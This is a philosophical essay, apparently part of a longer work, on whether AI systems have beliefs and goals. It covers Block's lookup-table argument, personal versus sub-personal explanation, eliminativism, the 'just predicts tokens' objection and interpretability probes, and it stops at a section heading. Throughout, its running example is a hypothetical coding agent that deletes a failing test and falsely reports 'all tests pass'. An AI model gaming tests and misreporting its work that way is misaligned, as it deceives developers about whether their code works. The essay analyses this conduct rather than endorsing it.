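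Even when an AI's goal is certain, its behaviour can be impossible to predict without knowing its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and whose goal is to produce as many good outcomes as possible. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper gives two causal models that fit everything the AI has seen equally well but give different results for these new patients. In the first, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%, while in the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and nothing in its record shows which it has learned.

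Testing the system on a few simulated patients with fixed blood pressure would answer the question. When such a test isn't possible, Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can sometimes still rule out particular choices, and that this is easier if the new condition was already common in training. Developers are most likely to worry about conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as an agent's first access to live customer data.

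## Can two systems behave alike and yet do different things?

An observer can often find out which of two hypotheses about an agent's goals is right by putting the agent in new situations. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine on which this method would fail, because it responds sensibly to everything the observer could try but seems to have no goals or thoughts. If he is right, two coding agents could issue the same commands and reports in every possible situation, and only one of them might have deceived its user.

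### A reply for every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges are easily fooled, Block drops the judge and gives his opponents a better definition, in which intelligence (having thought or reason at all) is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This avoids the usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour. A paralysed person still has the capacity, and so does a clever person pretending to be stupid. It is also hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it.

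Block then explains how to build such a thing:

1. Set a time limit, say an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time.
2. Have a very large team of programmers list all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. Record the list on tape.
4. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

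The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. He thinks the argument also works for a robot that sees and moves, because a camera of limited resolution can record only a finite number of different films in an hour.

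The list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is roughly 10⁸⁰. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible inputs of 100 tokens, which is a short paragraph. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful options for each, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which still makes 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

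### A body run from Mars

In a 1983 example that Byrne discusses, Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer uses an enormous list of what a typical human would do given any history and any present stimulation. The body behaves just as a person would, but Peacocke says it has no beliefs or desires and is only a "Martian marionette".

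Peacocke's example is persuasive partly because the body is controlled from somewhere else. But Byrne thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should make no difference to our opinion of the body's mental life. This seems right, because when a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop, the model choosing its commands is often in a distant data centre, and nobody thinks that this affects whether the agent has goals. If we ignore the distance, Peacocke's example differs from Block's machine only in having a body.

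If a person on Mars were making the decisions, however, the agent would be that person, not the body. Block compares this to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Suppose a company secretly paid people to type the commands of its "AI" coding agent. The test would still be deleted, but the person who typed "all tests pass" would have deceived the developer, and the software would only have passed the message on.

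Byrne calls Peacocke's verdict debatable, and thinks interpretationism could be true even if the verdict is correct, since the ideal interpreter may know how the body works. But if the interpreter also had to know whether the Martians were real thinkers, she would first have to check that they weren't puppets of the Venusians, and so on without end.

### Could anyone build it?

The most obvious reply to Block is that his machine is physically impossible. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. He assumes that people talk at 200 words a minute, which he puts at about 17 bits a second, so each extra second makes the machine's table about 100,000 times larger. He also assumes, very generously, that one bit fits into the Planck volume, a unit far smaller than any known particle. A machine the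 size of the universe could then manage about 37 seconds, but allowing for the billions of years signals would take to cross it reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

Block replies that this doesn't matter, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such an account. Dennett dismisses this reply in *Get Real* (1994). If an object attracted iron but lacked the internal alignment that magnets have, he argues, physicists would have far more important things to worry about than whether to call it a magnet. He says that in the actual world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing Test.

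Shieber's calculation helps anyone who has to judge real systems by their behaviour. Shieber argues elsewhere that a Turing Test can itself reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions that critics want to add. No table could last several minutes, so we can infer that a system that does isn't a table. But this is an inference about mechanism, and we would need to make it only if being a table mattered to a system's intelligence. So the reply from physics shows that we can often do without looking inside, but it doesn't undermine Block's claim about what intelligence consists in.

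### Who did the thinking?

Dennett also thinks that Block has misdescribed the machine. Looking up an answer can show foresight, as when a navigator takes to sea a book of tables with the hard trigonometry already worked out. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to remarks people might make, the replies would still have shown his wit. Similarly, a table of clever answers would be the product of intelligence, even if we couldn't tell whose.

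Block agrees that the intelligence is the programmers'. The disagreement is over whether this makes the machine intelligent, and it doesn't seem to, because the machine, unlike Wilde, didn't write its own lines. In a closer comparison, which Block borrows from other philosophers, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliant games without being a brilliant player. Anyone who replies that the intelligence lies with the builders therefore concedes that the same moves or words can come from an intelligent player or a go-between, and that we need to know how they were produced to tell which.

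Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He therefore thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and not merely because the intelligence it displays came from its programmers.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks this is too quick. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he imagines starting with a program that models a human mind and applying automatic optimisations that replace calculation with stored results, until only a table is left. This process needs no team of writers. If the original program had mental states, he argues, we should grant them to the optimised version too, so we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent. He also points out that the table would have to store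 a time for every character as well as the words. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would be recognisable as a machine.

This does make the toaster comparison look superficial. But optimisation guarantees only that the outputs stay the same, and the dispute is about whether the thinking is preserved too. A program that multiplies numbers can be optimised into a table of products, which no longer multiplies anything. McDermott's argument is also little use to someone who thinks behaviour alone is enough for a mind, since on that argument a lookup table has a mind only because of the program it came from.

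### A minimal condition on the inside

Interpretationists can accept that Block's machine isn't a thinker and add a condition to exclude it. Responding to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without the search growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block calls this a capitulation, because it is a condition on internal processing. He also thinks the condition is badly chosen. If it means that the search must never grow exponentially, it may exclude humans, and if it means only that the growth must stay manageable for long enough, some version of his machine may pass. By 1994 Dennett readily accepted that a brain full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs and said that "There has to be structure".

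It is difficult to say how much internal structure a system needs in order to have beliefs. Pautz (2021) discusses Robert Williams's version of interpretationism, which requires a separate inner state for each of a system's core beliefs. Block's machine fails this requirement, but creatures that plainly have beliefs might fail it too. Pautz imagines someone's twin, with the same experiences and the same dispositions to behave, whose brain is a network that can't be divided into a separate state for each belief. If you switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, you would never notice, and it is hard to believe that your beliefs would come and go. Pautz would exclude Block's machine because it isn't conscious.

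Under Williams's condition, language models might lack beliefs because of how their networks store information, and under Pautz's we would have to know whether they are conscious. An interpretationist can answer Block's example with a weaker condition, that a system has no beliefs if all it does is retrieve prepared replies. She then gives up the claim that behaviour is always enough, but she can still hold that, for any system that isn't a lookup table, the best interpretation of its behaviour determines what it believes.

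Block is careful not to overstate his conclusion. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and trade with us, but whose minds work on different principles from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of process can't produce intelligent behaviour. Block suspects that intelligence needs some "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say what that is.

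The argument therefore shows, at most, that some mechanisms rule out an intentional description, which is much weaker than showing that the description refers to a mechanism. A chess player's win is honest only if nobody was signalling moves to her from the audience, but calling it honest doesn't describe how she chose her moves. Similarly, "it deceived the user" might be false of any system that only looks up its replies, even if the sentence implies no theory of how deceivers work. Its truth would still depend constitutively on mechanism, but only because some mechanisms would make it false.

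Even this conclusion depends on the intuition that the machine has no thoughts, which a determined behaviourist can reject. It also doesn't affect descriptions such as "deleted a file", which would be just as true of an agent controlled by a table.

### Are language models lookup tables?

A language model is not a table of conversations, because the table wouldn't fit in the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), which take up about 32 gigabytes, or 2.6 × 10¹¹ bits. Even if each bit could store a whole reply, the model would have replies to only a negligible fraction of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible short paragraphs. It produces an output for any of them, so it must compute most of its replies.

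A more serious suspicion is that models have memorised their training text and recite it. To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models (100,000 to 20 million parameters) on random strings of 64 tokens. The tokens came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carried 11 bits and each string 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so if a trained model makes it possible to encode them in fewer bits, it must have stored something about those particular strings. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

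At that rate, the model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text came to 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed by anywhere near that factor. Other estimates of capacity differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), using a similar method on random labels, found about 0.8.

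With ordinary text it is harder to separate memorising from learning. A model that correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ as 1267650600228229401496703205376 may have seen the number or may have worked it out. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the language. In outline,

memorised bits = bits needed to encode the text with the reference model − bits needed when the trained model is available too.

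If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 40 with both models, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. By this measure, models stored details of individual passages until they reached their capacity. As the training set grew beyond that point, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting text outside the training set.

Morris and colleagues also gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage to see whether they would complete it word for word. Models trained on very little text could complete every passage they had been trained on. Models trained on enough text completed their training passages hardly more often than new ones, which suggests that they succeeded because the endings were predictable. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so we can't conclude much from this result about passages that appear many times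 in a training set.

Millière and Buckner agree that models memorise some passages verbatim but aren't literally Block's machine, and they cite evidence that models produce text found nowhere in their training data. Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since shuffling the words of a long sentence would probably produce a new one. A better test is whether the new output is correct. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which models saw only sentences whose verb was directly next to its subject. The models still made the verb agree with its subject in new sentences where many words separated the two.

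Sceptics can fall back on the subtler claim that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on tasks similar to their training examples and badly on others. Millière and Buckner see some merit in this, because small changes in how a task is worded can make a model's performance collapse. But people also do better on familiar problems. Interpolation is also different from retrieval, and Block's argument doesn't show whether a system that interpolates can have beliefs.

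We can't tell from a model's total capacity how it produced any particular sentence. Even if a model can't have memorised most of its training text, it could easily have memorised "all tests pass", which must be one of the most common ways to end a programming report. A developer could check whether her agent's report depends on the results by making tests fail in unusual ways and seeing whether the wording changes. If the agent writes "all tests pass" whatever the results, it is behaving much like Block's machine for that sentence, even if it is inventive about everything else.

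## Is intentional explanation independent of explanation by inner parts?

Suppose engineers could trace every step that led a coding agent to delete a test. It isn't obvious how this would affect the explanation that the agent wanted the test suite to pass. The engineers might have discovered what the want consisted of, shown that the agent never had it, or answered a different question. Philosophers have defended each of these views about human beings, usually using a distinction that Dennett drew in 1969, before he wrote about the intentional stance.

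### Pain and nerves

A woman touches a hot stove and snatches her hand away because it hurts. In *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett held that once we have said that she was in pain, that she knew where it hurt and that this made her react, we can explain nothing further in terms of people and their sensations. Anyone who wants to know more must turn to the brain and nervous system, but then, he wrote, "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well". Her nerves carry signals but don't feel pain. Dennett called the explanation that mentions her pain *personal* and the one that mentions her nerves *sub-personal*.

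He said that the distinction was already implicit in the work of Gilbert Ryle and Wittgenstein. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, explains that both thought some questions about people sound like requests for information about internal machinery when they aren't. "How does she move her hand when she wants to?" may be one. Physiologists can say a good deal about muscles, but Hornsby suggests that Ryle and Wittgenstein might have answered "She just can" if the question was what it is for a person to do something because she wants to.

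Even in 1969, Dennett treated some states of mind differently from pain. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract, quotes a passage in which he says that for something to be a person's real reason for acting, one of the information-processing events that cause the action must have the content of that reason. So if Larry went to the barber's for a haircut, something in his brain that was about the haircut must have helped cause him to go. This goes further than Davidson, who required the want to be a physical event but didn't require its content to be found in the brain's information processing.

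Dennett replaced the everyday word "awareness" with two technical terms, one for what a person can report by means of the brain's language system and one that doesn't require reporting. Both still apply to whole people, but when they apply depends on facts about people's parts. In the same book, then, he treats pain as beyond mechanical explanation, makes reasons depend on mechanism, and revises the everyday concept of awareness in light of mechanism. The abstract concludes that distinguishing the two levels doesn't commit anyone to a single view of how they are related. That seems right, and it means that "it was in pain" and "it did it for this reason" may need different treatment.

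### A level of its own

Hornsby thinks that what Dennett said about pain also holds for beliefs, desires and reasons. She contrasts people with gases. The gas laws explain how a gas behaves, and the motion of its molecules explains the same behaviour. She expects nothing similar for people, because giving someone's reasons for an action shows that it made sense for them to do it, and no fact about neurons could show that. John McDowell likewise holds that such explanations make things intelligible by showing that they are roughly as they rationally ought to be. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* connects this with Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between a "space of reasons" and a "space of causes".

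Hornsby's main argument begins with Descartes, who thought that the soul moves a gland in the brain, which then makes the hand move. The soul can't be trying to move the gland, since people who move their hands needn't know anything about glands. But if it is trying to move the hand, it seems to have a magical power over something it doesn't touch. Hornsby thinks physicalists face the same problem if they say that trying to move one's hand is an event in part of the brain. That part is too far away to move the hand directly, and to move it indirectly it would have to know which nerves to use.

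Physicalists will reply, as Hornsby expects, that they never said a bit of brain tries to do anything, and this is a good reply. When a coding agent deletes a test, no component of the agent deletes it, but nothing needs to happen beyond what the network and the programs around it do. It can be a mistake to say of a part what is true only of the whole, even if the whole does nothing beyond what its parts do together. Hornsby could answer that deleting a file isn't yet acting for a reason, but then her case depends on the claim about what makes sense, and the story about the gland adds little to it.

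Her view also doesn't automatically extend to language models. She says it is as if her word processor believed she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, though of course it believes nothing. If the personal level is independent because people are rational agents, we must show that a model is a rational agent before claiming the same independence for explanations of its behaviour. *Beyond persons* (2008) takes the broader view that a complete account of any agent, rational or not, biological or artificial, needs the distinction between levels. On that view, we could ask about a coding agent as a whole and about its computations without calling it a person.

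Dennett moved away from the idea of an independent level of explanation. By the late 1970s he described sub-personal theories as attempts to explain what a whole person does by how her subsystems interact. For example, someone who wants a computer to understand questions in English can divide the job into recognising questions, telling subject from predicate, and ignoring irrelevant readings. She can then keep dividing these jobs until each is so simple that a mechanism can do it without understanding anything.

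Critics objected that this describes parts in words that fit only the whole, like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Dennett replied that what parts of the brain do is similar enough to guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. Hornsby thinks Dennett thereby abandoned his earlier position, since a person becomes just one more system towards which someone can usefully take the intentional stance. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, disagrees, and thinks the distinction was meant from the start to show that an explanation by parts could still be psychological. Both readings have some support in the 1969 book, because it treats pain and reasons so differently.

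### Where reasons run out

Drayson calls explanations by earlier events *horizontal* and explanations by components *vertical*. A thrown stone might explain horizontally why a window broke when it did, and the molecular structure of glass explains vertically why it shatters as it does. Even Hornsby accepts that brain science can explain vertically how people are able to see, speak and move, but she denies that it can explain why somebody did something for a reason.

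José Luis Bermúdez has argued that this division of labour fails because some horizontal explanations have gaps that only sub-personal facts can fill. Skilled action is one example. A tennis player hits the ball across the court because her opponent is out of position. This explains where she aimed, but not how her racket met the ball at the right angle, which she may have had no beliefs about.

A defender of autonomy can say that her reason was never meant to explain the angle. That reply is fair, but it works less well when a sub-personal event decides which action takes place. Suppose a coding agent has about equally strong reasons to delete a test and to ask the developer first, and the random draw of one token determines which it does. "It deleted the test because it wanted the suite to pass" may still be true. But with the same want and a different draw, it would have asked. The explanation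 leaves out the draw, which made the difference and wasn't one of the agent's reasons.

More recently, in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (Bermúdez, 2026), he considers a suggestion from the philosopher Marko Jurjako about how to connect the two levels. It draws on active inference, a theory that organisms perceive and act so as to minimise surprising events. Beliefs, desires and neural processes would all be ways of carrying out that one task. Bermúdez finds the suggestion promising but doubts that such a general description of the mind is precise enough to yield step-by-step procedures. He compares it to saying that the body's function is to keep its internal conditions stable.

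In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Robert Rupert goes further and denies that there is a separate personal level. He lists a dozen features that philosophers have attributed to personal-level states, such as being conscious, belonging to the whole organism and making sense of action. He points out that contrasting properties don't amount to different levels, since otherwise statues and train cars would be on different levels. In his view, the best scientific models of behaviour mix supposedly personal and subpersonal states without sorting them. He doesn't deny that people have beliefs, and beliefs may well appear in those models alongside factors that aren't part of common sense.

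Rupert mainly objects to how philosophers use the distinction. They set aside awkward evidence about the brain by saying that it concerns the sub-personal level. A molecular biologist couldn't dismiss awkward findings from biochemistry that way. She would have to show that those particular findings made no difference to her question. This is a strong argument, and it applies equally to anyone who says that facts about activations *can't* bear on what a model wanted.

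But Rupert's standard is whether something helps to explain behavioural data, and we also use intentional descriptions to judge whether something was a mistake, a breach or a sensible thing to do. Consulting an existing proof was fine for Phan and colleagues' ordinary user and cheating for their job interviewer, and we couldn't tell which case we were in from a better causal model of the agent. The independence of the personal level is much easier to defend for these judgements than for the "because" in "it deleted the test because it wanted the suite to pass".

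### Could the mechanism replace the belief?

Suppose an agent believes a test is obsolete, and engineers have found a state of its network, S, that is involved whenever the agent acts on this belief. Whether a description of S could replace talk of the belief depends on how S and the belief are related.

The belief might be *identical* to S, just as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion. William Lycan identified each kind of mental state with something going on in one of a person's functional departments. In that case, as Drayson points out, the two kinds of explanation refer to the same set of states. S causes whatever the belief causes, so engineers could cite S instead. But the identity might hold only case by case, as in Davidson's anomalous monism. Engineers could then replace "it believed the test was obsolete" with a physical description on each occasion,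 but no single description would work for all of them.

Alternatively, S might *realise* the belief, which means that believing a test is obsolete is a matter of having some state that plays a certain role, and that S plays it in this network. Another company's model could have the same belief with nothing in it like S, just as one program can run on different chips. A description of S could then replace the belief in explaining what this model did. It couldn't replace the generalisation "it deletes tests that it believes are obsolete", which might be true of both models. (Jerry Fodor, who thought that having a belief is standing in a computational relation to an inner representation, left it open whether such states are identical or more loosely related. He later doubted that the question had much substance.)

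Or S might only *enable* the agent to have the belief. McDowell distinguishes what enables a creature to be in a state of mind from what constitutes its being in that state. Learning how a visual system works helps us understand how an animal can be informed about its surroundings, but the animal, not its visual system, becomes informed. If S only enables the belief, replacing the belief with S would mean talking about something else. Rupert objects that enabling is too vague to support much, since the right air pressure also enables people to think. He adds that if we make the connection tighter, so that the workings of S make the belief intelligible, we lose the reason for treating the belief as independent of S.

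These differences would matter to the engineers. If the belief is identical to S, the absence of S from a second model is evidence that the model lacks the belief. If S only realises the belief, its absence shows very little, because something else in the second model may realise the same belief. If S enables the belief, engineers who find S damaged may conclude that the agent can no longer believe such things, but a complete description of S would still not explain what believing them consists in.

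### Sixteen facts about animals

There might also be nothing in the network for the belief to be identical to or realised by. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if the human mind is a neural network of a certain kind, then nobody has ever believed anything. The argument goes like this:

1. Common-sense psychology is a theory, and beliefs are among the things it postulates.
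2. According to this theory, beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, and one can act as a cause while another does nothing.
3. Some neural networks store information without having any such separate states.
4. If networks like these give the best account of human belief and memory, the common-sense theory is wrong, and the better theory contains nothing similar enough to beliefs to count as what they really were.
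5. In that case, there are no beliefs.

To support the second step, they describe Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They also describe Inspector Clouseau, who hears from a butler that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other or both, just as we do with Larry's two reasons for going to the barber's.

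For the third step, Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It had 68 connection weights and five other adjustable numbers, called biases. They trained it to classify ten sentences as true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six as false, such as "Fish have fleas". After training, its output was above 0.9 for each true sentence and below 0.1 for each false one. It also correctly classified two sentences that weren't in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

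No part of the network corresponds to the fact that dogs have fur, since many weights contribute to every answer and each weight contributes to many answers. When the researchers trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", it differed from the first in many places, and they could find no part that stored the extra fact. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored fact helped to cause a particular answer.

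The fourth step depends on whether the things an old theory described turn out to exist when a new theory replaces it. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but they exist. Caloric, the elastic fluid that people once thought was heat, doesn't exist, because nothing in the modern theory of heat is much like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit there is no general rule for telling these cases apart. Lycan thought that beliefs, like the planets, would turn out to exist, as inner states that carry information but have few of the properties we expected.

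Defenders of belief have attacked almost every step. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* notes that arguments of this kind presuppose that common-sense psychology is a theory, which followers of Ryle and Wittgenstein deny. Hornsby rejects the second step. If sub-personal facts were never supposed to repeat the explanations we give of people, we have no reason to expect separate beliefs to show up as separate parts. Dennett can reply similarly, since he takes a belief to be a pattern in behaviour. However, neither reply explains what makes it true that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train.

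Another suggestion is that the network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in its hidden units when it receives the sentence "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues answer that people go on believing things when they aren't thinking about them. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. The belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions can't act separately, because the same weights produce them all.

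The most damaging reply is that separate causes don't need separate parts. When two notes sound in a room, the same air carries both, and no molecule belongs to only one note. We can still filter out either note, and one may have cracked a glass while the other didn't. A network might store facts in the same overlapping way. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a hidden encoding is possible and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must show that it is likely. In 1990 there was little evidence either way. Researchers now look for such encodings in language models with probes, small classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's activations.

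Language models have made parts of this debate out of date. Critics, including Dennett, doubted that the networks under discussion could ever grow to hold a few thousand facts. Others objected that you can tell Henry where his keys are in one sentence, whereas a network would need retraining. A language model can also learn such a fact from one sentence, which is added to its token history without changing its weights. Someone can make it forget the fact by deleting the sentence and running the model again.

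So what Ramsey and colleagues thought impossible is easy in a language model for facts written in an agent's notes. A developer can delete the remark that a test is out of date, keep the remark that it is failing, and see what the agent does. Facts that the model learned in training are harder to remove one at a time, and they are closer to what the 1990 argument was about. Even for facts in the notes, the experiment shows what the agent would do without one of them, which may not settle which one it relied on when it had both.

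The argument is therefore weaker against beliefs than against certain explanations that cite them. On Dennett's account or Hornsby's, a model could still believe that a test is obsolete even if its stored facts can't act separately in any sense. But there might be no answer to whether it deleted the test because of that belief or because of another one that also favoured deletion.

### "It only predicts the next token"

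People today who dismiss talk of a model's beliefs say that the model only predicts the next token, so it can't have wanted anything. They rarely mention hidden units.

The word "predicts" describes pretraining well, because the text has an actual next token and the network can be right or wrong about it. The word fits less well when a model that developers have trained further with rewards acts as an agent. If the model writes a delete command, for example, there is no existing text for the command to match. The network still computes a probability for each token, but these probabilities now determine what the agent does, and training has adjusted them according to whether earlier outputs earned rewards.

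The bigger problem is the word "only". In principle, someone could calculate the probability of each word a novelist might write next, given the words already on the page. An accurate list of these probabilities would not settle whether she was thinking. Someone could make the same kind of list for Block's machine, a lookup table that picks at random among its stored conversations. Since this kind of description fits a novelist, a lookup table and a language model, it can't show by itself that any of them has no thoughts.

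Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models have beliefs and intentions, call this sort of reasoning the "Just an X" fallacy. Someone gives a true description of a system's low-level workings, puts "just" in front of it, and concludes that no higher-level description is true. Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is much the same mistake. Someone denies that a system has a cognitive capacity only because its workings can also be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction.

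To repair the argument, the critic needs to add the premise that nothing that works by producing one token at a time can have beliefs or aims. Block offered a premise of this kind about lookup tables, and supported it by describing how the machine finds its replies and explaining why this isn't thinking. But "predicts the next token" describes only the form of the network's answer, not how the network finds it.

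The philosopher Christian List makes a more general argument from levels of description. On his account, each level has its own vocabulary and its own range of possible states. The facts at a lower level determine the facts at a higher one, but many different lower-level states can correspond to one higher-level state, and the lower-level vocabulary may have no word for what they have in common. We shouldn't expect to find "wants the suite to pass" in a list of activations, just as we shouldn't expect to find "inflation" in a chemical analysis of banknotes. List holds that we have good reason to think intentions are real when our best higher-level explanations need them.

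A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that language models have aims, because a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. A higher-level description also has to explain something before we should accept it. Rupert notes that people once distinguished witches from other women fairly consistently, by real features such as warts and living alone. There were still no witches, because those features had nothing to do with the power to put a curse on anyone. Similarly, people may agree about when a model "wants" something even if the want explains nothing.

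The sceptic's best option is to drop the appeal to tokens and propose a rival explanation at the same level as the want, for example that the model writes what a person would probably write in that situation. This is a serious hypothesis, particularly for models that have only been pretrained, and it makes different predictions from the hypothesis that an agent wants its test suite to pass. A pure imitator should delete failing tests roughly as often as the programmers whose work it learned from, whether or not the deletion achieves anything. If a developer blocks deletion and the agent makes the suite pass in some other way that is rare or absent in its training text, that is strong evidence against the imitation hypothesis.

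The sceptic might reply that the model is imitating a programmer who wants the test suite to pass by any means. That could explain even an unusual trick, but only by using the imagined programmer's desire to predict what the model will do. The explanation would then still rely on a desire, and the remaining dispute would be whether that desire belongs to the model or to a character.

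## What does looking inside a model add?

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of their small network that stored the fact that dogs have fur. Researchers now search for stored facts in language models with billions of weights, and they often find activation patterns that seem to correspond to a particular fact. An interpretationist can treat such a pattern as a clue to what the model believes. Other philosophers think a belief has to *be* something of this kind, so a model without anything like it would have no beliefs, even if describing it as having beliefs predicted its behaviour well.

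### What an inner state has to do

According to representationalism, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske as proponents. For Dennett, a coding agent believes a test is obsolete if attributing that belief to the agent reliably predicts what it does. A representationalist also requires the network to have a state that represents the test as obsolete and can help produce a delete command.

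Researchers often call such states "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes what that part represents. They recommend the older terms *vehicle*, for the internal state that does the representing, and *content*, for what it represents. In a printed sentence, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the meaning. A researcher who finds a pattern of activations has found a possible vehicle, but needs an argument that its content is "this test is obsolete".

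Millière and Buckner describe what most theories of representation ask for:

- **Information.** The state reliably occurs when the thing it represents is present.
- **Use.** The system relies on that information, so changing the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits the content.
- **Error.** The state can be wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how reliable the connection has to be. For Dretske, a state *s* carries the information that *p* only if P(p | s) = 1 under suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state makes *p* more likely, so that P(p | s) > P(p). The weaker condition is easy to meet. When a model reads a long error log, many of its activations will make it more likely that some test has failed.

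The possibility of error is harder to explain. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is that the state has a function. Frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so a frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it. In a language model, training selects states by strengthening those that contribute to good outputs.

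### Keys and cabinets

Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The hypothesis is that some pattern of activations represents the subject as plural.

1. To test for information, researchers record the model's activations on many sentences and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If **a** is the list of activations and **w** the list of the probe's weights, the score is **w·a** and the probability of a plural subject is 1/(1 + e^(−**w·a**)). A score of 3, for example, means 95%. If the probe also works on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry the information.
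2. To test for use, they intervene. If **w** has length 1, subtracting 6**w** from the activations changes the score from 3 to −3, so that the probe now gives only a 5% probability of a plural. Everything at right angles to **w** stays the same. If the model then prefers "is" to "are", it was relying on this information.
3. To test for error, they look at the model's mistakes. Suppose it writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe reads the subject as plural, and shifting the activations towards the singular makes the model write "is", then the model probably chose the wrong verb because it had misrepresented the subject. If the probe reads the subject as singular, something went wrong at a later stage.

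Such interventions work in practice. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing a model's information about grammatical number made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

Without the intervention, a probe's success may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Goldstein and Levinstein explain this with Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activations might have contained only a record of the moves, and the probes might have learned the rules and used them to work out the position. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to represent a different position. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is good evidence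 that it had been using a representation of the board.

Grammatical number is a fact about words, but a belief that a test is obsolete is about a file. Learning to predict text doesn't obviously give a network's states the function of tracking anything outside the text. Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo have argued that post-training can give them that function, because human raters reward answers for their accuracy. Coding agents may be an even clearer case, because their reward often depends on what a program does when it runs.

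### A log of an agent's attitudes

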